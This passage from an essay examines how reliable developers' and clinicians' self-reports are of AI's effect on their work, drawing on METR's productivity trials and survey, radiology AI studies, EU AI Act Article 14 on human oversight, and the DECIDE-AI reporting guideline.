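Researchers have both asked software developers how AI affected their work and measured the effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%,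 but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

The developers recorded how long each task took, so the measured times were also self-reports. Becker and colleagues used these reports, rather than independent timing, to show that the developers' estimates of how much time AI had saved were wrong. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so none could see the difference directly. A radiologist is in the same position when someone asks her whether she would have found a bleed without the software.

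The parallel with clinicians is limited because the developers overestimated a benefit, whereas a clinician who denies being misled is denying a harm. The developers also had no obvious reason to feel ashamed of having saved time. The trial supports general doubts about people's estimates of how AI affected their work, but it doesn't show that people tend to deny AI's influence. Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* quotes Rush as saying that the study does not fully explain why the developers' perceptions were so far off.

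The slowdown also applies only to tools from early 2025. In a follow-up that began that August, METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Ten of them had taken part in the original trial, and their tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than these estimates, but it considers the data unreliable.

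The reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even on half of their tasks. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers. A hospital could have the same problem with its unassisted baseline. The radiologists who rely most on the software may be the least willing to read 50 scans without it, and a test that left them out would probably understate the software's influence.

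METR has become wary of people's general estimates of what AI does for them. Between August and October 2026 it reviewed the AI developer Anthropic, where staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

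### Uses of testimony that don't depend on self-insight

METR learned about the missing tasks from developers. A log of completed tasks doesn't include the ones people never submitted, so without the developers' accounts METR might have accepted its small estimated speedups as accurate. One developer explained that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. To report this, he only needed to know what he had done and why, not how AI affected his thinking.

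Clinicians can similarly report kinds of failure that researchers didn't think to look for. In the chest X-ray study, low ratings reflected specific mistakes, such as the model describing a tube that wasn't there. One radiologist's report of such a mistake is little evidence of how common it is, but it gives the developer a reason to search other outputs for it.

Testimony can also explain a result about workload. The list of abnormalities saved the radiologists hardly any time, they said, because a word such as "pneumothorax" still left them to find and describe the abnormality. Timings alone would have shown that the list didn't help, but not what to change. Only the radiologists can say whether a faster reading felt easier or more rushed, so a hospital that plans to raise their quotas because of AI would need to ask them.

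When a clinician overrides the software, the log records that she disagreed but seldom why. The same entry could come from someone with a sound clinical reason or from someone who overrides the software whenever it slows her down. The CT model, for example, did not systematically use patients' earlier scans or medical histories, so a radiologist might see from last year's scan that a flagged lump hasn't grown and dismiss it. Her reason is easy to check against the earlier scan, and if several radiologists give it, the developer knows what information the model lacks.

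Other remarks are best treated as hypotheses. Suppose several radiologists say that they check the software less carefully near the end of a shift. They could be wrong, since tired people may remember those hours as more careless than they were. But researchers can still use the remark to choose a comparison. In the hospital's test, they could vary when the wrong outputs appear and see whether radiologists accept more of them late in a session.

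METR (2026) takes a similar view of surveys in its own field. After surveying 349 technical workers, it concluded that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, but that surveys are cheap, cover many people and can address questions that other methods can't. It suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about the gains from AI, because their answers may be less biased than the workers' own. The closest equivalent in a hospital might be the staff who review missed diagnoses and so at least see how the cases turned out.

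### Human oversight in European law and in research reports

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician as the "final filter" for AI output and warns that people are not always effective or consistent in that role.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, as most diagnostic software does. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would delay the rules for high-risk systems and ease those for medical devices, so the effect on hospital software depends on the outcome of those proposals.

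Under the same article, providers must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable these people to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

A warning in the manual and some training might satisfy the part of the article about awareness but would not satisfy the whole article, because a radiologist can know about automation bias and still miss a thin bleed. Neither the warning in Vicente and Matute's experiment nor the training of the doctors in Pakistan fully protected people from wrong advice.

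Learning about a bias may change what people say more than what they do. In METR's survey, its own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group, and METR suspects this was because they knew about the earlier trial. Their estimates may have been more accurate than the other groups', or they may have overcorrected. The survey did not include a measurement of their work that could show which. Similarly, clinicians who have taken a course on automation bias might begin to report more influence from AI but follow its advice just as much as before.

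However, Article 14 does not specify how a provider must show that oversight is effective. It sets no limit on how many wrong outputs may get past the overseer and requires no unassisted baseline. A provider could argue that trained staff with a working override button are enough. A test with seeded errors would be much better evidence, because it would show how often staff used the button when they should have.

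DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline by Vasey and colleagues, covers what researchers should report about early, small-scale studies of AI decision support in live care. They should describe how far users agreed with the system, when and why users departed from its recommendations, and, where applicable, when users changed their minds because of it. They should also report significant errors, including those by users, and explain how they identified them. Neither a high average rating on a questionnaire nor a statement that the clinicians knew about automation bias would provide this information.

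Even so, a study could follow DECIDE-AI and still miss some AI-induced errors. The guideline covers reporting, so it doesn't require researchers to record clinicians' opinions before they see the AI's output or to have anyone work without AI. If the radiologist who read the scan with the thin bleed had taken part in such a study, she would not have departed from the software's recommendation or changed her mind, so the study would have recorded her reading as agreement unless someone checked the later scan.
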